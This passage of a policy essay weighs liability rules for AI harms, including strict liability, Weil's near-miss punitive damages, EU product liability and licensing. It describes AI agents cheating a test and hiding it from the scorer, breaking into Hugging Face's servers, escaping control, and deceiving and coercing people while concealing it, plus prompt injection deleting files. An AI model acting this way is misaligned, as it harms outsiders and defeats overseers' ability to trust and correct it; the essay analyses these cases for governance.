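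Even a 1% share of the blame would amount to $63 million of the $6.3 billion. But if Binance bought the tool or its underlying model from another company, the contract probably determines the supplier's liability. Business software suppliers commonly limit theirs to about a year's fees.

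## Strict liability and damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause, meaning that they pay however careful they were. If a small harm reveals that a system could have caused a catastrophe too large to compensate, Weil argues that the developer should also pay for having run that risk.

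The argument starts from the fact that a developer keeps the revenue from a model, while much of the danger falls on people who never bought anything from it. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. In the podcast interview *28 – Suing Labs for AI Risk* (AXRP, 2024), Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the company. But if we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected cost of the lives lost is $80 billion, so a company that had to bear that cost would decline the gamble.

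A tax on risky models could work in the same way, but it would be harder to set than a carbon tax, because two models of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, while every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. Liability is also more practical for AI than for carbon emissions, because victims can usually trace an AI harm to a particular system and so know whom to sue.

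In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that negligence leaves out too many of the choices that create risk. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, a victim may be unable to name a precaution that would have worked. Strict liability removes that burden. It also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, because they have to pay for accidents even if they took all the customary ones.

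Ramakrishnan disputes this account of negligence. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, which would probably satisfy a jury if true. The two professors therefore differ most over developers that lose control of a model despite taking every reasonable precaution, because Weil would still make them pay.

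### Routes to strict liability

Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under the current version of the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Weil believes that training and deploying some AI systems would meet this test, but said on the AXRP podcast that courts are unlikely to apply it to any kind of software unless someone convinces them of the danger.

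Ramakrishnan sees several obstacles to strict liability. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, such as blasters, and not to those who sell them, such as gun shops. As more companies build powerful models, it will also become harder to call the activity uncommon. And a court would have to decide which abilities count. Attacking a power grid without human help presumably would, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in code would, whether the code is sophisticated or simple. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the risks against the reasons for taking them, which negligence law already does.

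Another route is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. Some scholars would treat AI systems like employees for this purpose. This would fill the gap in negligence law for purely financial losses, but it requires a court to treat software as capable of wrongdoing. The court would need a standard for judging whether a model was careless, which could be the conduct of a careful person or of a typical model of the same generation. It would also have to decide whether the developer or the deployer counts as the employer.

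Control failures are also hard to classify under employment law. An employer is often liable for an employee who does the assigned job by forbidden means, but usually not for one who goes off on business of their own. OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on the test OpenAI had set them, which suggests forbidden means. But they were also trying to hide their cheating from OpenAI's scorer, which is harder to describe as serving the employer.

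A legislature can avoid these arguments by writing the rule itself. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, covers cases in which an AI system does wrong without any human intending it. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user could not reasonably have known. The bill would make the developer pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Many legal wrongs require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, so the bill lets a court presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer in a person who behaved the same way. The developer may try to rebut the presumption.

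Senator Victoria Gu, one of the sponsors, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI". It is narrower than "strict liability" suggests. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a House bill on the same subject, a developer is not liable if it proves that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. It is also not liable if the harm to an outsider came from a "capabilities failure", which seems to mean that the model was not good enough at its task. This is in effect vicarious liability by statute, because the developer's own care is irrelevant and the court judges the model's conduct much as it would judge a person's.

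The Senate bill stalled when a committee recommended on 18 March 2025 that it be held for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Legislators tried again with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), introduced on 27 February according to LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026). It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" for conduct that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime in an adult human, provided that no user or intermediary intended it or caused it through negligence. The bill competed with many other AI proposals, as Rhode Island legislators put forward at least nine distinct ones in 2026, up from about four the year before. News From The States' *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (2026) reports that the Senate leadership made one on AI companions a priority. H 8052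 had apparently not become law by the summer, since Ramakrishnan's article, which cites work from July 2026, still describes negligence as the only liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

The New Jersey Legislature's *GAI Accountability Act* (2026), or A5090, would instead impose civil penalties on generative AI platforms that engage in harmful activity, including the exploitation of children. Two Democrats introduced it on 14 May 2026, and it went to the Assembly's science and technology committee. The legislative session runs into 2027, so the bill may still advance. Such penalties do not by themselves compensate anyone a company has injured.

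### Pricing a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone cannot cover the harms that worry Weil most. If a model killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and most claims would go unpaid, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Weil therefore wants developers to pay earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

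The standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

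Some injuries say more than others about the risk of catastrophe, and Weil's formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, takes account of this. The punitive damages S for one claimant are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate.
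- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose half of the $10 million in the drug trial went to people the system had deceived, and half to people it had harmed by miscalculating a dose. Better control of the system's honesty would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so the harm from deception has an elasticity of 1. Better arithmetic would do little, so the harm from miscalculation has an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the deceived group shares about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the other group about $330 million.

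The formula leaves a large ambiguity about how to account for the frequency of near misses. Suppose each release of a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 billion, and that a near miss with victims who can sue happens once in 100 releases. The developer pays nothing for the other 99 releases, so it must pay $100 billion for each near miss to cover the whole risk. Weil's formula gives that answer if CT is an estimate made before release. If a near miss would cause $10 million in injuries and has a 1% chance of happening, its expected cost is $100,000. The actual damages are 100 times as large, so the formula multiplies the $1 billion by 100.

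But Weil also describes estimating CT by working out how much harm the system has actually done, and the clinical trial example follows that method. The award would then be only $1 billion. A developer expecting to pay $1 billion once in 100 releases would set aside $10 million per release against an expected harm of $1 billion. Only the larger award achieves Weil's stated aim, which is for developers to expect to pay roughly the harm they expect to cause.

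Weil told AXRP that insurance policies seem to top out at around $10 billion, although the original paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. If the limit is $10 billion, the larger award of $100 billion would itself be uninsurable, and many developers could not pay it.

American law on punitive damages would also have to change. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be unprovable in most AI cases. The Constitution also limits their size. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, whereas Weil's trial participants would receive 200 times their ordinary damages. There is some precedent for a higher ratio, since in 1993 the court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more.

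Economists have long wanted courts to drop the malice requirement for punitive damages. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that these damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying, whether or not it acted maliciously. Courts did not adopt the idea, perhaps because many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) admits that judges are unlikely to be more receptive now and looks mainly to legislatures, which could also announce the rule before the first accident. Weil also suggests diverting part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the oddity of paying someone $20 million for a $100,000 injury.

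### Who sets the odds

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by several orders of magnitude. Under Weil's scheme, a jury would hear rival experts and decide what probability a reasonable developer, knowing what the defendant knew or should have known, would have estimated when the system was trained or deployed. The experts could use tests to estimate the probability of each danger. For example, if they estimated a 5% chance that a model could disable a power grid, and a 0.2% chance that it would do so if it could, the probability of that danger would be 1 in 10,000. They would then add up the expected harm from every such danger they could think of. The total would be a minimum, because they would miss some.

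Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of this kind, even if no one writes it down. A regulator has to make the estimate before anything has gone wrong and also has to know which precautions to require, so Weil prefers liability to relying on licences alone. A jury can at least examine a real failure. Weil told AXRP that juries' estimates can be rough as long as they are not systematically too high or too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

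That argument is convincing for awards a company can afford, but it fails for awards in the tens of billions, because no company can pay more than it has. A developer never pays the excess when a jury sets damages far too high, but it keeps the difference when a jury sets them far too low. Developers would therefore pay too little on average, even if juries were unbiased.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler method. A court would use a checklist of the ways an AI system could kill everyone, count how many applied to the case, and increase the damages by a fixed rule for each. This would limit the jury's discretion. Weil objects that many of the items have no yes-or-no answer (a system can be partly self-improving, for instance) and that the total would track the real risk only loosely. Weil would accept a statutory formula based on quantities that juries could estimate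 reliably, but does not think anyone can devise one yet.

### Catastrophes without warning

The scheme depends on dangerous systems causing smaller harms first, which people in AI safety call warning shots. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that systems might be either harmless or good enough at deception to get away with something terrible, and neither kind would lead to a lawsuit in time to prevent it.

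Weil describes two ways a warning might come anyway. A system with narrow goals might have no reason to avoid being caught, like the one whose only goal was to complete its drug trial. Or a system might attempt something ambitious, such as defrauding people online to gather resources, and fail. Few such cases need to occur, because a developer that expects to pay for a near miss will take precautions beforehand. But Weil concedes that if developers can be confident that near misses are very unlikely, liability won't deter them enough and other policies will be needed.

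The earlier example supports the concession. If near misses occurred once in 10,000 releases instead of once in 100, the damages for each would have to be $10 trillion. No court could collect that sum, which equals the cost of the catastrophe.

Developers might also prevent near misses without making the catastrophe less likely, for example by training models never to upset members of the public in small ways. The elasticity term discourages this by attaching most of the damages to injuries that share causes with the catastrophe. How well the scheme resists the tactic depends on how courts calculate CT. If they estimate it before release, a developer that halves the number of near misses doubles the punitive award for each one that remains, so its total punitive damages stay the same. If they use the harm that actually occurred, halving the near misses halves what the developer pays. Under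 either method, a developer that eliminates near misses altogether pays nothing, however likely the catastrophe remains.

### Rivals

Competition between developers creates a danger that victims' lawsuits cannot address. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model's parameters, and Chinese laboratories learn enough from them to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta contributed to the accident, but no court would make it pay. For such cases, Weil would supplement liability with other measures, such as international agreements and exemptions from competition law that let companies cooperate on safety.

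Under "shared residual liability", a proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), each firm would bear part of the cost of its competitors' catastrophic failures. A company that found a better way to control its models would therefore have a financial reason to share it with everyone. It would also pay for accidents it had no power to prevent, so it would presumably demand a way to inspect its rivals. Under Weil's scheme, a company has no comparable reason to share, since a competitor's accident costs it nothing and may even win it customers.

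### Benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers will withhold models worth having if they must pay for all the harm they cause but earn only a fraction of the benefit, with the rest going to other people.

Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. An average answer is worth $5 to the user, earns the developer 10 cents and causes $1 of expected harm, because a few people will misuse the information. Society gains $4 from each answer. Under strict liability the developer loses 90 cents per answer, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence it owes nothing as long as answering was reasonable. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would also discourage medical diagnosis and the release of open-weight models that outside researchers use for safety work. Ramakrishnan notes that liability has probably driven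 some vaccines off the market.

Weil would deal with the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that helps outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not affect particular decisions. A developer that receives $1 billion a year from the government still loses 90 cents whenever its model answers the question about medicine. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no agency could run one for everything a general-purpose model does.

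Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument where a model answers questions or a person misuses it, but the objection is much weaker for control failures. Nobody benefits when an agent steals credentials, so nothing useful is lost if making the developer pay for the theft prevents it, although this may also discourage useful tests and products that carry that risk. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability confined to clear malfunctions would largely avoid the objection, but still prefers to let the developer defend its precautions. The Rhode Island bills come close to that narrower version because they cover only conduct that would be wrongful if a human did it.

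### The Hugging Face case under Weil's scheme

The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities fits the Hugging Face attack better than it fits most releases of AI models. OpenAI was using its models rather than selling them, so it resembles a blasting company more than a gun shop. The activity is also uncommon, since few organisations run powerful models with lowered safeguards to test how well they can attack software. But the doctrine covers physical harm, so the dispute over whether the rebuilt servers count as damaged property would probably arise again.

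A statute modeled on Rhode Island's H 8052 would cover conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and the break-in plainly qualifies. But the bill has a gap when the developer is also the user, because it applies only if the conduct did not result from the user's negligence. Read literally, OpenAI could avoid strict liability by showing that it had run the test carelessly. Hugging Face would then have to sue for negligence. A judge would probably resist that reading, but the drafters could close the gap by adding a sentence.

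To set near-miss damages, a jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer with OpenAI's information would have thought could happen, such as the agents tampering with models that thousands of companies download. Suppose the jury puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, for an expected cost of $100 million. Suppose also that outsiders lost $10 million, including $8 million lost by Hugging Face, and that all the injuries have the same elasticity. If CT is the harm that occurred, it is $10 million, and Hugging Face would receive $80 million in punitive damages. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, and a test like this had a one in ten chance of causing losses that large, CT is $1 million and Hugging Face would receive $800 million. These inputs are invented, and a jury's might not be much better founded.

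The elasticity would be easier to argue about. Stronger isolation and a rule requiring staff to pause any test they do not understand would have protected Hugging Face and also made a catastrophe less likely. Removing the impossible tasks from the benchmark might have prevented this attack but would have done little to change what the models were willing to do. If most of the sensible precautions would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, Hugging Face would have a strong claim to a high weighting.

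OpenAI has admitted 80 or more losses of control, which suggests that warnings are currently common. But under Weil's scheme, a developer pays damages for a near miss only if someone is injured and sues. An agent that escapes, does no harm and is switched off may provide just as much information about the risk of catastrophe, but its developer would pay nothing.

Weil's punitive damages are hardly necessary for the Binance theft, because the $6.3 billion loss is below the roughly $10 billion that insurers may be willing to cover. Strict liability would matter more, but H 8052 would probably not help Binance. If the thieves took over an employee's account and gave the AI tool its orders, a court could treat them as the user, and they intended the harm. If they manipulated the tool with planted text, Binance would have to show that it had not been negligent in giving the tool so much access.

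## Product-safety rules

When a phone charger explodes, the manufacturer pays for the damage, and in many countries the victim need not prove anyone was careless. A regulator can also order the remaining chargers off the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, used this example in a debate on 22 October 2026 to argue that AI companies should meet the same standards as other manufacturers. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, quotes her asking why "we let Silicon Valley get away with it".

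Product law is milder than the strict liability Weil proposes, because the victim has to prove that the product was defective. A developer whose model is as safe as people are entitled to expect owes nothing, even if the model hurts someone. But the victim can point to what the product did and doesn't have to find out who in the company made which decision. Product law also allows recalls, which can take a dangerous product out of use before it hurts more people.

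### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to account for AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires each member state to adopt the same rules in its national law. The new rules cover only products that companies start selling or using after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985, which left unclear whether software was a product.

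Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the developer's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand. If the underlying model is defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer. These companies cannot use a contract to reduce what they owe the victim, so the kind of liability cap that may protect a supplier against Binance would not protect it against an injured consumer.

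A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, given the product's foreseeable uses (including some careless ones) and any ability to learn after sale. A warning label does not make an unsafe product safe. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This is the most useful passage for control failures. A developer could not escape liability by showing that nobody told the agent to behave that way.

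Robustness failures such as security weaknesses can also be defects, and the developer owes just as much if a criminal exploited the weakness. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes a consumer's AI assistant delete the family's files. The developer might argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete protection from prompt injection, since specialists doubt it is possible. That argument may succeed if the attack was elaborate, but people who buy an assistant to read their email can surely expect that one message will not destroy their files. The court may reduce the award if the user carelessly failed to install a security update.

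### Proof, updates and defences

Suppose an AI agent, asked to tidy a home computer, deletes twenty years of family photographs without any attacker's involvement. The owner has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but knows almost nothing about how the agent works. Under the directive, the owner must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the agent's record of the commands it ran. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and earlier complaints, within limits that protect trade secrets. The developer may also have to compile new documents and present them in a form the owner can understand.

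The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose this evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Deleting photographs that nobody wanted deleted looks like an obvious malfunction, though the developer could reply that the owner's instruction was ambiguous. Once the owner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

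This is close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt, but the European court's presumption is about the product, so the developer cannot rebut it merely by proving that its staff were careful.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. A software developer cannot use this defence for as long as it can supply updates, because it still controls the product. The developer is therefore liable if it makes a safe agent dangerous through an update or fails to supply an update needed for safety. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, but a substantial modification restarts the period.

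A developer is also not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence does not cover a known defect, even one that nobody can fix, so a developer could hardly rely on it for prompt injection. A developer whose agents misbehaved in an entirely new way would have a better chance, but only until somebody published an account of the problem. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

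### Whose losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work.

The owner of the deleted photographs could therefore recover the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed. If the owner were a part-time photographer who sold some of the pictures, those pictures would not be covered, because the rules exclude data used even partly for work. If the agent had ruined the laptop itself, the photographer could still claim for it, because the rules exclude a laptop only if its owner uses it solely for work.

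The exclusion of purely financial losses is more serious. If the agent emptied the owner's bank account instead, the directive would give the owner no claim, although a contract or national negligence law might. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses this gap alongside JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

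Even if the new rules had applied at the time, these limits would have excluded nearly all the harm in the two 2026 cases. Hugging Face is a company, it used its servers and repositories for work, and the directive distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data. OpenAI could add that it never put the main model on the market. Binance is also a company, and its loss was financial. Some of its customers are natural persons, but a court would probably treat stolen coins as a financial loss too, and Binance has replaced almost all of them. The directive fits much better when an agent on general sale damages a private person's computer.

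### Article 15 and technical standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, before any harm occurs. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems, and developers can use backup or fail-safe plans to help achieve this. It must also resist attackers who tamper with its training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes.

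An engineer cannot tell from the word "appropriate" how many hostile inputs a recruitment system may get wrong. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU has officially published a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the duty the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but then has to make its own case that the method is good enough. The committees that write the standards, on which industry is well represented, therefore have considerable influence over how safe a system has to be.

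Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late, so an amending law known as the AI omnibus postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive, because victims cannot use a violation of Article 15 to obtain a presumption of defect until the article applies.

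Article 15 would not have covered either of the 2026 cases even if it had been in force, because the list of high-risk uses includes neither a laboratory's test of its models' hacking ability nor an exchange's internal engineering tool.

### The AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Product Liability Directive and help victims who sue for fault under national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

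The proposal covered companies as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law compensates. Hugging Face could therefore have relied on it in a European court, which it cannot do with the Product Liability Directive. But the benefit would have been modest, because Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The proposal helped most with proving causation, which is the easiest part of Hugging Face's case.

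The European Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability directive in 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports. That December, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Victims who sue for fault still depend on each member state's law.

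The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents have reopened the argument over AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that extends to testing and development, which would cover models that have not been put on sale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

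Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the omnibus, replies that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, also pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, and said that national governments had been reluctant to go further. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, answers that a fine can punish a company without compensating its victims. He is right that the Act leaves this gap, and the Product Liability Directive does not fill it for a business such as Hugging Face. Reviving the old text would not fill it completely either. To do that, the governments that resisted the text would have to accept something broader.

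A study that the European Parliament published in July 2025 recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* explains. If the new regime used the AI Act's definition of high risk, it would not cover either of the 2026 cases, for the same reason that Article 15 does not.

### Product liability in the United States

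American courts recognise manufacturing defects, such as a cracked brake disc in a well-designed car, but claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings. Ramakrishnan uses California's standard jury instructions to explain design cases. The claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect.

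In a warning case, the claimant argues that the company should have told users about a danger. It is hard to prove that the victim would have followed a warning, so some courts presume that they would have.

American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia*, a federal court held that Character.AI's chatbot was one, but a California court had earlier refused to treat social media platforms as products. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how companies also use contracts to make customers responsible for supervising systems the customers cannot understand. When a system fails, the company can blame the customer for not catching the mistake. That argument is weaker against outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no chance to supervise the system.

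Ramakrishnan argues that product liability fits general-purpose models poorly and should at most supplement negligence. It applies only when a company sells or distributes a product, so it does not cover stolen or internally used models. It also directs the jury's attention to design, although the mistake may lie elsewhere. If a developer's staff overlook signs that a customer is using a model to attack a power grid, the model's design may be good. Engineers also do not design the parameters that training produces. A jury told to imagine an alternative design may neglect the more useful question of how thoroughly the company tested the model.

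Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability developed to protect consumers and still tends to favour them. After a bomber made a weapon from fertiliser, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the manufacturer because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The victims were not farmers, and the court did not count their own expectations. AI developers often have to choose between the interests of users and those of third parties, for instance when a safeguard against biological weapons also hinders honest biologists.

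These objections are convincing for the Hugging Face attack, where the main mistakes were poor isolation and the decision to continue the test. They are much weaker for an agent sold to the public that deletes someone's photographs. They are also weaker in Europe, where courts ask what the public at large is entitled to expect and claimants do not have to propose an alternative design.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

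The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, can investigate defects and require recalls. Ramakrishnan points out that American AI developers face no comparable regime. Since cars now depend heavily on software, NHTSA's experience is a useful guide to how an AI recall might work.

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after several Teslas using driver assistance had hit stationary emergency vehicles. Its staff eventually reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role. They concluded that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it agreed to recall about two million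 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States.

Tesla sent a software update over the internet, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had kept crashing and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Although millions of cars had received the update without going to a garage, this did not show that drivers were now paying attention.

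Narrower faults are easier to correct. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It dragged the pedestrian about six metres while pulling over, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, which also protected the public while engineers worked on the repair.

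### Recalling a model

Under the AI Act, recalling an AI system can simply mean disabling it. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can also demand information and impose fines. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

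If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone at once or return to an earlier version, which makes the recall more complete than most car recalls. But switching it off may also disable every product that businesses have built on it, and the earlier version may have its own faults. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering downloads but cannot retrieve the copies that people already have.

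Repairing a model is harder than withdrawing it. Cruise could describe the situation its cars had handled wrongly and specify what they should do instead. A developer that retrains a model not to use stolen credentials has to check that the model will also refuse in situations nobody has tested, and that the retraining hasn't made its behavior worse in other ways. A regulator would need to agree on tests before the model returned to use, and to check it again afterwards, as NHTSA did with Tesla.

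OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was in effect a recall. A regulator would be more interested in GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack and which OpenAI has since released. The Product Liability Directive's preamble allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That makes sense for two pacemakers from one production line, but two models from one laboratory can behave quite differently, so the regulator would have to test Sol itself. Recalling either model would not improve the isolation of OpenAI's next test.

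The obvious remedy for Binance's AI tool would be an update that narrowed its default permissions. If Binance's engineers could restore the old permissions, the update would have the same weakness as Tesla's.

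## Government licences

Under a licensing law, a developer must ask the government for permission before it trains or releases a model, and the government can refuse. A recall comes later, because a regulator can recall a dangerous model only after somebody has noticed the danger.

The argument for requiring permission in advance is that money cannot compensate for some kinds of harm. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, a court could do little for the victims. Weil designed punitive damages to address such risks early, but they work only if a near miss injures someone who can sue. A licensing requirement applies even if no one has been injured, and it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless, and would lose if the evidence were unclear. An applicant for a licence has to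 show that its model is safe enough, and cannot put it on the market if the evidence is unclear.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually acted after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in response to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The industry survived, and flying became safer. Mark and Scher doubt that people would get the same chance to learn from a disaster caused by a system that surpassed human intelligence.

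Licensing can also impose costs by delaying a model's release. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and a government review would halve that chance, saving $5 billion in expected harm. If the public would gain $1 billion a month from using the model, the review is worthwhile as long as it takes less than five months. If the possible loss were only $1 billion, the same review would save $500,000, far less than the cost of a single day's delay. Accordingly, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wanted licences only for the riskiest AI activities and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

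### How a licence would work

A release licence covers putting a model on the market, and a training licence covers building it. Anderljung and colleagues thought a release licence might not be enough, because a model can be stolen before its release, companies often use models internally first, and a developer might never intend to release some models. Three years later, the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one its developer never intended to release.

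A law that requires licences for training runs has to specify which runs need one. Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so the law has to use a criterion that can be measured in advance, usually the amount of computing power. A licence to release a model can instead depend on what the finished model can do.

The company then submits its evidence. For a training licence, this could include a plan to protect the model from theft, a risk assessment, and a register in which staff record safety incidents. Developers commonly save copies of a model during training, so the regulator could also require tests of these copies. For a release licence, the company would supply test results on dangerous capabilities, such as designing a biological weapon, and on controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. Independent auditors could supply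 some of this evidence.

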